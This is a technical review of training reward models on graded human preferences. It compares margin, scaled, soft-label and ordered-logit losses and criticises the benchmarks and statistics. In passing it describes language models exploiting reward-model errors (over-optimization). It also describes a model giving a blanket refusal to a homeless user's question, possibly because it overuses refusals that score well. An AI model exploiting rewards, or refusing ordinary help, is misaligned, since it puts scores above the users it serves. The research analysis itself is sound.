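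Afsharrad and colleagues call their work the first principled mathematical framework for training reward models on graded preferences, and write of ordinal regression that "this machinery has not been applied to preference learning". Taken literally, the second claim is wrong, because Agresti published the same model decades earlier, with a latent score for each item, logistic noise on the difference, symmetric thresholds and the same seven grades. He credits earlier uses to Gerhard Tutz in 1986 and to David Cox and Joyce Snell in 1989, and notes that a standard procedure in the SAS statistics package could fit the model. Afsharrad and colleagues cite the general theory of ordinal regression from 1980, but not Agresti, Tutz, or Rao and Kupper.

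*Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) still treats a four-grade version of the model as a standard example alongside Bradley-Terry, and *When Less Is More* (2025) builds a general model for graded comparisons without a tie.

The claim about reward models is narrower and harder to dismiss. Liu, Ge and Zhu had already fitted the three-grade case to reward models in 2024, and Chen and colleagues had done so for DPO. Liu, Pan and colleagues had published a framework for any number of grades, stating an assumption about annotators and proving what follows from it. Afsharrad and colleagues list that paper among the heuristics because it leads to soft labels, which undersells it. However, the framework doesn't give the probability of each grade at a given reward gap, so it can't be used to learn the spacing. Afsharrad and colleagues seem to have contributed the full seven-grade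 likelihood on the rewards of a language model, and an analysis of what goes wrong when a large network memorizes the labels, a problem that could not arise with Agresti's five ribbons.

Cattelan also describes work from 1997 and 2001 that gives groups or individuals their own thresholds, because some people use only part of a scale. The 2026 method of Afsharrad and colleagues fits one set of thresholds to everybody. If one annotator says "much better" from a perceived gap of 1.5 and another only from 3, a model with shared thresholds counts the first annotator's readier use of the label as evidence of a wider gap.

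Fitting separate thresholds for each annotator would remove the advantage that habitual exaggerators have under the margin loss and the scaled loss. If an annotator marks every winner "much better", the fitted ζ₃ falls to zero, and the loss on their labels becomes −log σ(Δ), the loss for an ungraded vote. Fitting these thresholds requires a dataset that records who gave each grade, before any averaging.

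## Do graded labels make reward models more accurate?

In Meta's own test, the Llama 2 margin raised the reward model's average accuracy by half a percentage point. Two later papers compare more loss functions on NVIDIA's HelpSteer data.

### Three losses on the same pairs

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the 6,766 training pairs of HelpSteer2-Preference with the plain loss, the margin loss and their own scaled loss. The margins in the margin loss and the weights in the scaled loss were 1, 2 and 3 for the three grades. They trained with each loss twice, starting once from the ordinary chat model and once from a reward model they had already trained to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings of single responses. The table gives the scores on RewardBench, whose overall score is the average of four categories.

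| Loss | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall | Overall, starting from the rating model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.3% | 90.5% | 97.9% | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 78.5% | 94.6% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 83.5% | 93.2% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The scaled loss gets the highest overall score from both starting points, beating the plain loss by 1.2 points in one case and 1.0 in the other. With 2,985 prompts, an overall score has a standard error of about half a point, so these leads are suggestive but not conclusive. The scaled loss does worse than the plain loss on reasoning.

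Wang and colleagues picked their models in a way that adds more luck to the scores. For each loss, they tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved copies of the model from each run on RewardBench, and reported the highest score. Each figure can therefore be the best of twelve. When they started from the chat model, the plain loss did best at the highest learning rate they tried, so an even higher one might have improved its score. They also tried only one set of margins, although Meta's small margins did slightly better on average than its large ones, which are three times the size.

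Other choices in the same paper had effects of about the same size as the choice of loss. The best scaled model scored 93.7%. Keeping the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely lowered this to 92.7%, and averaging all the annotations instead of the closest three lowered it further, to 92.3%. Removing 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench lowered the score from 93.7% to 93.3%, which Wang and colleagues describe as not very different. By that standard, the plain and margin losses in the last column, which are 0.3 points apart, are not very different either.

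Starting from the rating model helped the plain loss about as much as switching to the scaled loss did, with both reaching 92.7%. But the rating model had already scored 93.0% before any training on comparisons. Further training with the plain loss lowered its score slightly, the margin loss left it unchanged, and only the scaled loss raised it.

The ratings are graded labels too. Annotators scored each response from 0 to 4, and the difference between two responses' scores has a correlation of 0.90 with the graded preference. A model that starts from the rating model and trains with the plain loss has therefore already learned something about preference strength. The runs that start from the chat model test more cleanly whether grades help, and in those runs the margin loss gave no overall improvement.

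Wang and colleagues also built DPO versions of the three losses and concluded that the scaled one performs best, but the evidence for this is thin. The plain, margin and scaled versions differed by less than the reported error on both Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts (52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with error bars of nearly 3 points), and AlpacaEval 2.0 (40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of 1.7). The scaled version did score highest on MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn conversations (8.74 against 8.66 and 8.58), but Wang and colleagues had used MT-Bench to choose which checkpoints to report.

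The margin could have little effect in DPO because the best β for that version was 0.001. At that value, a reward gap of 1 requires the relative probability of the two responses to change by a factor of e^1000, so in practice every gap stays close to zero. Margins of 1, 2 and 3 then give pairs gradient weights of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. These weights are nearly equal, so the margin version was close to plain DPO.

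### Six losses on three models

Afsharrad and colleagues ran a broader comparison of six losses, with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on both HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Three use numbers set by hand (margin, scaled and soft labels). The three that learn thresholds are the ordered logit model with symmetric thresholds, the same model with separate thresholds, and the all-threshold loss. Afsharrad and colleagues report that their methods "consistently match or exceed the baselines" and that the symmetric version is the most effective. The table compares that version with the best hand-set loss in the same setting.

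| Dataset and model | RewardBench: best hand-set loss | RewardBench: symmetric thresholds | RM-Bench: best hand-set loss | RM-Bench: symmetric thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2% (margin) | 84.3% | 65.7% (margin) | 65.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 80.0% (scaled) | 77.9% | 63.0% (scaled) | 64.7% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 80.7% (soft labels) | 76.8% | 62.7% (soft labels) | 63.7% |
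| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.5% (soft labels) | 80.7% | 67.3% (scaled) | 67.6% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 75.6% (scaled) | 74.9% | 62.0% (margin) | 60.1% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 73.0% (scaled) | 76.4% | 60.9% (margin) | 61.5% |

The symmetric version wins in three of the six settings on RewardBench and four of the six on RM-Bench, so it is not consistently better. However, the comparison puts it at a disadvantage, because it is measured against the best of three losses, chosen after the results were known, and picking the highest of three scores favors losses that did well by chance.

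Averaging each loss over the six settings is fairer. On RewardBench the symmetric version averages 78.5%, ahead of the scaled loss (76.8%), the margin loss (75.4%) and soft labels (73.8%). On RM-Bench it averages 63.8%, and the margin loss is second at 62.8%. The symmetric version may well be the best of the six losses, but its leads over the next-best loss, 1.8 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench, are only slightly larger than their standard errors, which are about 1.6 and 0.9 judging by how much the leads vary between settings.

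Afsharrad and colleagues used a single random seed, so they have no direct measure of how much scores vary between identical runs. Comparing their two ordered logit versions gives a rough one, because the only difference is that the symmetric version learns three thresholds and the other learns six. With Zephyr on HelpSteer3, the symmetric version scores 76.4% on RewardBench and the other 68.5%. With Mistral on HelpSteer2, they score 64.7% and 58.0% on RM-Bench. Three extra parameters in a network of seven billion are unlikely to lower accuracy by seven or eight points by themselves. Either training with separate thresholds is unstable, or scores vary a lot between runs, in which case a four-point lead in one setting is weak evidence.

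Safety scores are a likely source of this variation. NVIDIA excluded unsafe prompts from the HelpSteer data, so a model's safety score depends on how it happens to generalize to prompts unlike those it was trained on. Across the six losses and six settings, safety scores on RM-Bench range from 51% to 91%.

The largest gain on RewardBench, from 80.2% to 84.3% with Llama on HelpSteer2, comes mostly from reasoning, where the symmetric version scores 80.4% and the margin loss 70.3%. The same comparison on RM-Bench shows no gain in reasoning. The symmetric version scores 55.0% on maths and 50.8% on code, and the margin loss 56.3% and 52.1%. These scores are all close to the 50% expected from guessing, so neither model can reliably tell a correct solution from a wrong one.

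A flaw in RewardBench may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on HelpSteer3 that the preferred maths answers in RewardBench are in a LaTeX box, while the rejected ones follow an "# Answer" heading. A reward model that gives boxed answers higher scores will therefore do well even if it cannot tell whether the maths is correct. Improvement on the reasoning section is poor evidence of better judgement unless it also appears elsewhere.

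The scaled loss beats the margin loss in five of the six settings on RewardBench, as Wang and colleagues found earlier, but in only two of six on RM-Bench. The exception on RewardBench is Llama on HelpSteer2, the setting closest to the original experiment, where the margin loss leads by 4.5 points.

### Ties, tuning and the missing baseline

Even a reliable lead for the symmetric version would not show that grades caused it, because the lead could also come from training on ties. HelpSteer2 has 8,677 training pairs, including 1,911 ties (pairs labelled zero), and Wang and colleagues used only the other 6,766. An ordered logit model can learn from the ties, but the scaled loss can't. In the experiments described earlier, adding ties without any grades improved some of the language models.

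The tuning also favoured the learned thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues tried six penalty strengths and five learning rates for the thresholds, but list no similar search over the sizes of the margins, weights or soft labels. A comparison of accuracy should use the best settings for every loss.

Neither main table includes the plain loss, which ignores the grades, so the tables show how the graded losses rank against each other but not whether any of them beats the plain loss. If the plain loss had averaged 79% on RewardBench, it would have beaten every graded loss in the experiment.

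Afsharrad and colleagues compare the symmetric version with the plain loss once, in an error analysis with Llama on HelpSteer2. The plain model ranks 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly and the symmetric model 282, which give accuracies of 85.5% and 90.6%. The second count doesn't fit their main results. RewardBench has 358 ordinary chat prompts, 456 harder ones, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning, so the category scores they report for the symmetric model imply a minimum of nearly 400 errors. The error analysis may have used another saved copy of the model or counted pairs with equal rewards differently. Until someone resolves this, the 35% reduction in errors is hard to rely on.

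### Predicting the winner and predicting the grade

A model with thresholds can predict both the winner and the grade, by finding the interval that contains the reward gap. A developer might use these predictions to check whether the size of the gap reflects the strength of the preference, or to find pairs that need a second annotator.

Afsharrad and colleagues asked whether the thresholds have to be part of training. They trained Llama on HelpSteer2 with each of the hand-set losses, froze the rewards, then fitted thresholds to the training pairs. They compared these models with the symmetric version on 448 test pairs. The last two rows of the table come from the label frequencies that Wang and colleagues report, not from this experiment. They show how well two simple rules would do if the test pairs have the same mix of grades.

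| Method | Exact grade | Within one grade | Within two grades | Average error in grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled loss, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.67 |
| Margin loss, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.73 |
| Symmetric thresholds, trained jointly | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.06 |
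| Always guess "equal" | 22% | 55% | 83% | 1.40 |
| Pick the winner correctly 80% of the time, always guess "slightly better" | 27% | 71% | 91% | 1.15 |

Joint training does much better than fitting thresholds afterwards, and Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that later fitting can't replace it. But all three models with later-fitted thresholds do worse than always guessing "equal", so something went wrong with these baselines.

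The cause is probably overfitting. The margin model with later thresholds gets 77.8% of the training pairs within one grade and 95.7% within two, but it misses by three grades or more on about 40% of the test pairs. If its gaps on new pairs were only too narrow, it would have predicted "equal" too often and scored about as well as the constant guess. It scored much worse, so it must produce wide gaps on new pairs and often get the direction wrong. These models made five passes over the data, whereas Wang and colleagues stopped after one.

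Soft labels, which cap the gap, fit this account. They have the smallest average error of the three hand-set losses on the test pairs, despite having the largest on the training pairs.

A developer fitting thresholds after training would use pairs that the reward model hadn't trained on. The thresholds would then move outwards to allow for overconfident gaps, and at worst the predictions should be about as good as the constant guess. Afsharrad and colleagues tried two other fitting methods, but they don't describe fitting thresholds on held-out pairs. Their experiment is good evidence that thresholds fitted to memorized pairs fail on new ones, and that joint training avoids much of this. It can't show how much joint training improves on thresholds fitted later to held-out pairs.

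The last row of the table is a reason to expect a small gain. A model that predicts only the winner and attaches the same grade every time comes within three points of the joint model on every measure of accuracy. The 80% is an assumption, but at 75% the rule still gets 25% of grades exactly right and 68% within one, not far behind the joint model. Most of the apparent skill at predicting grades can therefore come from picking winners, and the joint model probably adds only a little information about preference strength.

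Afsharrad and colleagues also report 55% exact accuracy and 85% within one grade. Those figures are for a Llama model on the HelpSteer3 validation set, so they neither contradict nor replicate the 29.7% and 72.5% above. HelpSteer3's labels are also easier to predict to within one grade. In most of that dataset, the most common labels are "better" in one direction or the other. A model that always predicts "better" is within one grade on every graded pair whose winner it picks correctly, since the only other grades on that side are "slightly better" and "much better".

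### What a fair test would need

To isolate the value of grades, researchers have to train on the same pairs with and without them, using the plain loss as a baseline. They also have to treat ties the same way in every run, either by removing them or by splitting them evenly under losses that have no term for ties. They should tune every loss equally, including the sizes of the margins and weights. They should choose the final model using held-out human comparisons and run the benchmark only after that.

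Several seeds are essential when the differences are this small. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference requires about 16 runs per loss. A two-point difference requires about four. Repeating runs this way takes a lot of compute for a 70B model but is feasible for the 7B and 8B models that Afsharrad and colleagues used.

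Another control would test whether any benefit comes from the information in the grades or from the shape of the loss. Researchers could keep each pair's winner but shuffle the grades among the pairs, then train with the same scaled loss. The shuffled weights would vary as much as the real ones but carry no information about preference strength. If the model trained on shuffled grades were as accurate as the one trained on real grades, the benefit would come from something else, such as larger updates on a few pairs.

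Neither HelpSteer comparison meets all of these conditions. Meta's ablation did test on human comparisons with a plain baseline, but only for margins.

HelpSteer3-Preference has more than four times as many pairs as its predecessor, so it would have allowed a better test of the scaled loss. But Wang and colleagues trained their conventional reward models on it with only the scaled loss, citing their earlier result. That result came from fewer than 7,000 pairs, and the scaled loss may have lost its advantage on the larger dataset, just as Meta's margin stopped being useful enough to keep as Meta's data grew.

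Their results show that the loss affects accuracy much less than the data does. With the loss and the base model held fixed, accuracy on RM-Bench ranged from 73.5% for a model trained only on the code pairs to 82.4% for one trained only on the multilingual pairs. The earlier comparison of losses used only RewardBench, which turned out to be a poor predictor of accuracy on harder tests. The best model from that paper scored 94.1% on RewardBench but 70.7% on RM-Bench, and 48.0% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more attractive style.

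A developer with a fixed budget also has to weigh collecting grades against collecting more pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats preference strength as a way to make reward modelling more data-efficient. The obvious test is to train reward models on increasing numbers of pairs, with and without grades, and measure how many ungraded pairs are needed to match the accuracy from a thousand graded ones.

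HelpSteer3 also raises a problem with combining grades from different sources. One company's annotators graded the general, science and code pairs, and another's graded the multilingual pairs. The first group gave strong grades more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to be more decisive, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses more alike. The scaled loss gives the multilingual pairs less weight on average in either case, which is what the method intends if their responses really are more alike, but a mistake if their annotators were only more cautious.

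The model trained on all the subsets scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, lower than the multilingual model (82.4%) and the model trained on the three English subsets (79.9%). Wang and colleagues attribute this to how strongly each subset leads a model to favour long and heavily formatted responses. Unequal use of the grades could also have contributed, and training on the combined data with the plain loss would show whether it did.

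## Do graded labels make reward models more robust?

A reward model can be accurate on clean test pairs and still be fragile in use. Some of its training labels mark the worse response as better, and some annotators write "much better" where others write "slightly better" for the same pair. A language model trained against the reward also drifts toward responses that the reward model overrates, which are rare in ordinary test pairs. Graded labels could reduce one of these problems and make another worse.

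### How far annotators agree

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the two grades, so opposite verdicts of "much better" count at least nine times as much as opposite verdicts of "slightly better". The raw annotations score 0.489.

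The kappa of 0.489 covers both direction and strength, but it depends mostly on direction. Annotators who always agreed on the winner and picked the strength at random would still score about 0.8, so these annotators must often have named different winners. If they had picked the strength at random, a kappa of 0.489 would mean that two annotators name the same winner about 80% of the time. The true share is probably lower, because people disagree most about close pairs, where disagreement hardly lowers the kappa. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of 72.6% among OpenAI's labelers and 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers.

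Keeping the three closest annotations and discarding pairs where those lie more than two points apart raises the kappa to 0.843. Removing the pairs that average to zero raises it to 0.878. The filter would produce high agreement from almost any labels, so these values are weak evidence of the good reliability that Wang and colleagues infer from them. If three annotators chose among the six grades at random, 28% of the pairs would pass, and the kappa on those pairs would be about 0.8. With five annotators, no pair can fail, because at least three must prefer the same response, and grades favoring the same response are never more than two points apart. HelpSteer3-Preference uses the same averaging, so a high kappa after filtering would be weak evidence of its annotators' reliability too.

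The weakest grade also shows the largest imbalance between the two positions. Annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%, and "slightly better" accounts for 3.7 points of that 5.1-point gap. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may favor whatever they read last. If annotators do favor what they read last, giving weak grades less influence would remove some of that bias.

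### Strength without grades

Wang, Zheng and colleagues, a team based mainly at Fudan University, estimated preference strength from reward models instead of grades. They trained ten on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, all starting from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and differing only in the order of the training data. The strength of a pair is the winner's reward minus the loser's, averaged over the ten. (The two questions about a running routine, with an average gap of 0.0027, come from this experiment.)

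About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average, so on average the models gave the higher score to the response the annotator had rejected, even though they had been trained on that label. For one question about how to study for a test, the average was −5.86 with a standard deviation of only 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of −5.86 gives the recorded winner a 0.3% chance of being preferred.

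To check the estimates, the Fudan team sorted the validation pairs by strength and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 most positive pairs, 54.4% of those near zero and only 16.4% of the 500 most negative. So strongly negative averages identify labels that another judge would usually reverse.

They then trained new reward models on one tenth of the data at a time. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest strength did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two reached about 50% accuracy. The other six tenths all helped, but the strongest was not the best. On its pairs, the training loss fell quickly to zero while the validation loss rose, and the team thinks the model had learned surface patterns.

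The result for negative pairs does not prove that their labels are wrong, because the way the pairs were selected nearly guarantees that result. Their labels contradict the preferences in the rest of the data, so a model trained only on them learns the opposite of the majority view, whether the labels are mistakes or the honest opinions of a minority. HH-RLHF also mixes comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, and these can favor opposite responses.

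### Flipping, softening and widening

The Fudan team tried three changes. Flipping swaps the winner and loser in pairs whose estimated strength is negative. A soft label gives the recorded winner a target probability of 1 − α instead of 1. An adaptive margin subtracts the pair's estimated strength from the reward gap inside the loss. The printed formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would be a constant and wouldn't affect training. But the method changed the results, so the code presumably puts the margin inside.

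| Pairs, by estimated strength | Trained on alone | Soft labels | Adaptive margin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | Worse than guessing | Reduce the harm, as flipping does | – | Better than either one, once the labels are flipped |
| Fourth-lowest tenth | About 50% | Almost no effect | Slight gain | – |
| Highest tenth | Good, but overfits | Clear gain | Small gain | Best |

Flipping a wrong label makes it push the gap the other way, while softening it with α below 0.5 only weakens its push toward the wrong winner. With α = 0.1, the push falls from 0.50 to 0.40 at a gap of zero, and from 0.997 to 0.897 on a pair like the study question. Flipping is therefore a much stronger correction, but it does more damage where the annotator was right.

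On the strongest pairs, the soft label helps because it caps the gap, at 2.2 when α = 0.1. Adding a margin m moves the cap to m + 2.2. Together, the two changes give each pair a finite target that rises with its estimated strength, which neither does alone. This may be why the combination worked best.

When the margin is used alone and keeps its sign on negative pairs, the new model's gap is the ten models' average gap plus a learned correction. Let Δ be the new model's gap and d the ten models' average gap, both measured as first response minus second. The loss is −log σ(Δ − d) when the first response wins and −log σ(d − Δ) when the second does, which is the plain loss applied to Δ − d. If 75% of annotators prefer the first response, Δ − d settles at 1.10. The ten models should already have learned a gap of 1.10, so the new model ends up at 2.20.

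With enough data, then, this margin doubles every gap and leaves every ranking unchanged. Meta's margin always favors the recorded winner, while the ensemble's margin favors whichever response the ten models prefer. Early in training, labels that disagree with the ensemble therefore have almost no effect. When the new model's gap is zero, the gradient for the study question has a magnitude of 0.003, instead of 0.50 without the margin. It rises to 0.50 once the new model's gap reaches the ensemble's gap of −5.86.

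### Is the noise really noise?

On the full dataset, the Fudan team compared the plain loss with four methods: flipping, the margin, flipping with the margin, and soft labels on negative pairs with the margin on all pairs. They used three validation sets, one with the original labels, one with GPT-4's labels, and one with only the pairs where the two sets of labels agree.

The plain loss and the margin alone did best on the original labels, where they peaked at about 4,500 steps and then declined. On the other two sets they fluctuated heavily. The three methods that flip or soften labels were steadier and better overall. The margin alone overfitted much as the plain loss did, as expected if it mostly doubles the gaps.

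The team says the first two methods were overfitting to noise, but a model can't predict random mistakes on pairs it has never seen. If a model trained with the plain loss predicts the original validation labels better, some of the supposed noise must be a regular pattern in how these annotators choose. That pattern could be a bias that a developer would want to remove, such as a taste for confident answers, or a legitimate preference that GPT-4 doesn't share. Accuracy against GPT-4's labels isn't enough to determine which it is.

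### What happened in reinforcement learning

The Fudan team also trained language models against these reward models using PPO without the usual KL penalty. With the plain loss and with the margin alone, KL divergence rose sharply and fluctuated late in training. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, also fluctuated. With the three methods that flip or soften labels, KL divergence rose steadily.

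Flipping 10% of the labels probably made training steadier by making the labels cleaner. Narrower reward gaps could have the same effect, because they give the language model less to gain from each change, but they probably aren't the explanation, at least for flipping. The reward model trained with flipped labels gave more decisive rewards, and its predicted probabilities reached their extremes after about 5,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for the plain loss.

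GPT-4 then compared the answers on 100 ordinary prompts and 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. All four methods beat the plain loss clearly on the harmful prompts and by less on the ordinary ones. With 100 prompts, the standard error is up to five percentage points, so small differences between the four methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

In one example, the user was a homeless person who wanted to live in a Walmart. The model trained with the plain loss replied that it was an AI and could not provide any information. The model trained with soft labels and the margin advised against the idea and suggested local organizations that help people find shelter. One would expect a blanket refusal from a model that has learned that refusals score well and overuses them, although a single example can't establish that this happened.

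This is useful evidence about label noise, but none of it involves human grades. The preference strengths come from models trained on plain votes, so a developer can make the same corrections without collecting grades from annotators.

### Noise added on purpose

Afsharrad and colleagues tested human grades more directly by corrupting the HelpSteer2 labels before training. They used only the ordered logit model with symmetric thresholds on Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, they moved each corrupted label up or down one grade with equal probability. In the other, they replaced it with one of the seven grades at random.

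| Share of labels changed | Moved one grade: RewardBench | Moved one grade: RM-Bench | Random grade: RewardBench | Random grade: RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 66.9% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 65.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 64.7% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Randomly moving every label up or down by one grade, where the scale allows, leaves the RewardBench average slightly higher. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases in how annotators use the scale. But this noise isn't systematic, because each label moves independently and is as likely to move up as down. It also never reverses a preference. "Slightly better" becomes "better" or a tie, a tie becomes "slightly better" for a random side, and half of the strongest grades don't move because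 they are already at the end of the scale.

The plain loss would probably still work here too. After every label has moved, a developer who drops the ties still has the right winner on all the clear pairs and half of the slight ones. About a quarter of the remaining pairs would have a random winner, but these were originally ties, and annotators had already disagreed about them.

The same result can also be read less favorably to graded labels. If every grade can be wrong by one level without hurting accuracy, then distinguishing "slightly better" from "better" added little accuracy.

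The scores are also too erratic to show small effects. The RewardBench score falls to 80.8% when 75% of the labels move, then rises to 84.6% when all of them do. Nearly all of that rise comes from the reasoning category, which goes from 72.6% to 88.1%. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs is 41.8% in one set of scores and 48.7% in another, though both are apparently for the same setup without noise.

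A test of real differences between annotators would shift the grades consistently. If everyone exaggerated, writing "better" for a slight preference and "much better" for anything stronger, learned thresholds would move inward to compensate. The rewards would hardly change, except where the top two grades had merged. Fixed loss weights of 1, 2 and 3 can't adapt, so slight preferences would get two thirds of the weight of the strongest ones instead of one third. If only half of the annotators exaggerate, which is more realistic, a single set of thresholds can't fit both halves. The published noise tests leave out this case.

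Random replacement is a harsher test, but it reverses fewer preferences than the share of labels replaced. A random label favors the original winner three times in seven and is a tie one time in seven. Replacing a quarter of the labels therefore reverses the winner on only about 11% of the pairs that had one, and replacing half reverses it on about 21%. RewardBench accuracy falls by 3.9 points in the first case and 8.6 in the second.

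The plain loss has the same basic protection against random labels. If 75% of annotators prefer a response and coin flips replace half of the votes, the response's share falls to 62.5% and the fitted gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.51, but the response still scores higher. Afsharrad and colleagues ran no other loss on the corrupted labels, so their tests show that one graded method tolerates noise, but not whether it does so better than the plain loss.

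### Are the errors less severe?

Afsharrad and colleagues measure how far the worse response's reward exceeds the better one's when a reward model ranks a RewardBench pair wrongly. The average gap is 3.827 for the plain loss and 0.501 for the ordered logit model, or 87% less. They argue that the smaller gap makes the rewards safer for reinforcement learning, where a confident mistake can badly misguide the language model.

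These figures are in raw reward units, and the two models use different scales. The penalty on the thresholds also keeps the rewards small, and the plain model has no comparable constraint. Dividing the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.50 without changing any rankings.

Scale seems to explain nearly all of the difference between the two models' errors. The largest error is about 20 for the plain loss and 2.5 for the ordered logit model, a factor of eight, but in both models it is about five times the average error. These figures are what we would expect from two similar distributions on different scales, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe the plain model's errors as heavy-tailed and the ordered logit model's as tightly concentrated.

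The raw units matter if reward gaps are read as win probabilities. A gap of 3.8 in the wrong direction implies that the worse response would win 98% of the time, which is badly overconfident. But a model can avoid overconfidence by keeping all its gaps small, which makes it underconfident about the pairs it ranks correctly. An evaluation therefore has to include those pairs too, for example by measuring average log loss on held-out human votes. For a fair comparison, the plain model's rewards should first be rescaled on held-out pairs.

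For reinforcement learning, the scale of the rewards matters only relative to the penalty β. Dividing both the rewards and β by 7.6 gives the same trained language model. The number of errors doesn't depend on scale, and it falls from 433 to 282, but as described earlier, that count doesn't fit the main results.

### Wrong labels with strong grades

The scaled loss limits the effect of annotation errors only if annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones, as Wang and colleagues expect. The grade frequencies and standard deviation they report imply that, among pairs with a winner, about 43% are "slightly better", 36% "better" and 21% "much better". With weights of 1, 2 and 3, three made-up patterns of error give these results:

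| Wrong winners among "slightly better", "better" and "much better" | Share of the total weight on wrong labels, plain loss | Same, scaled loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 15%, 5% | 19% | 15% |
| 15%, 15%, 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 5%, 15%, 30% | 14% | 18% |

The first pattern is the most likely for ordinary chat, so the scaled loss probably helps there. The second could come from annotators accidentally clicking the wrong side. Something like the third could occur on specialist questions, where annotators give a fluent but wrong answer the top grade because they can't see the error.

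Even in the first pattern, each of the few wrong labels with strong grades does more damage, because the scaled loss changes the reward model most when it strongly disagrees with a "much better" label. These large updates help correct the model's mistakes, but they do the most harm when the label is wrong. A developer could guard against this with little effort by using the ten-model check to list the pairs where the annotator wrote "much better" but an ensemble strongly prefers the other response, and having someone review them.

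### When a language model trains against the reward

Label noise affects a reward model's average accuracy, but training a language model against it exploits its rare errors. If the reward model overrates one unusual kind of answer, training will make that kind common. Researchers call it over-optimization when the reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. The steadier KL curves in the Fudan experiment are encouraging but only indirect evidence of robustness, because a model can move away from its reference copy at a steady pace and still get worse.

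Chittepu and colleagues offer some evidence from DPO. They used the same score differences as margins in one version and as loss weights in another, then measured each version's win rate against plain DPO after one pass over the data.

| Llama-3.2-3B | Accuracy, one pass | Win rate, one pass | Accuracy, two passes | Win rate, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 68.7% | 57.6% |
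| Score differences as margins | 71.9% | 61.3% | 69.7% | 56.1% |
| Score differences as weights | 72.1% | 53.7% | 70.0% | 59.5% |

After one pass, the weights give the highest reward accuracy of the three but the worst language model, so choosing a loss by reward accuracy would have been a mistake. The same happened on the 5,000-pair subset, where the weights reached the best accuracy (64.0%) but a win rate of only 50.7%.

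The order reverses after the second pass. One possible reason is that large margins move the language model further from its reference copy at the same β, so it improves and overshoots sooner, while the weighted version can still improve. If so, the comparison after one pass reflects how far each model had moved more than which loss is better. Comparing the models at equal KL divergence would settle the question.

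Wang and colleagues used the same reward model, their best one, for both of their main reinforcement learning runs on HelpSteer2-Preference. They had trained it with the scaled loss, so these runs can't be used to compare the losses. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm had a large effect. PPO scored 58.6 on Arena Hard and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, scored 85.0, while the three versions of DPO differed by only 0.3 points. The REINFORCE model's answers were 27% longer than the original model's, which can be a sign that a model is exploiting the reward, but it also scored well on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for length.

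A direct test would train one reward model with each loss on the same human grades, put the rewards on a common scale, and train a language model against each reward model. People who did not label the training data would judge the language models' answers at regular steps in KL divergence. If grades make a reward model more robust, answer quality should rise for longer before it falls when the loss uses them.
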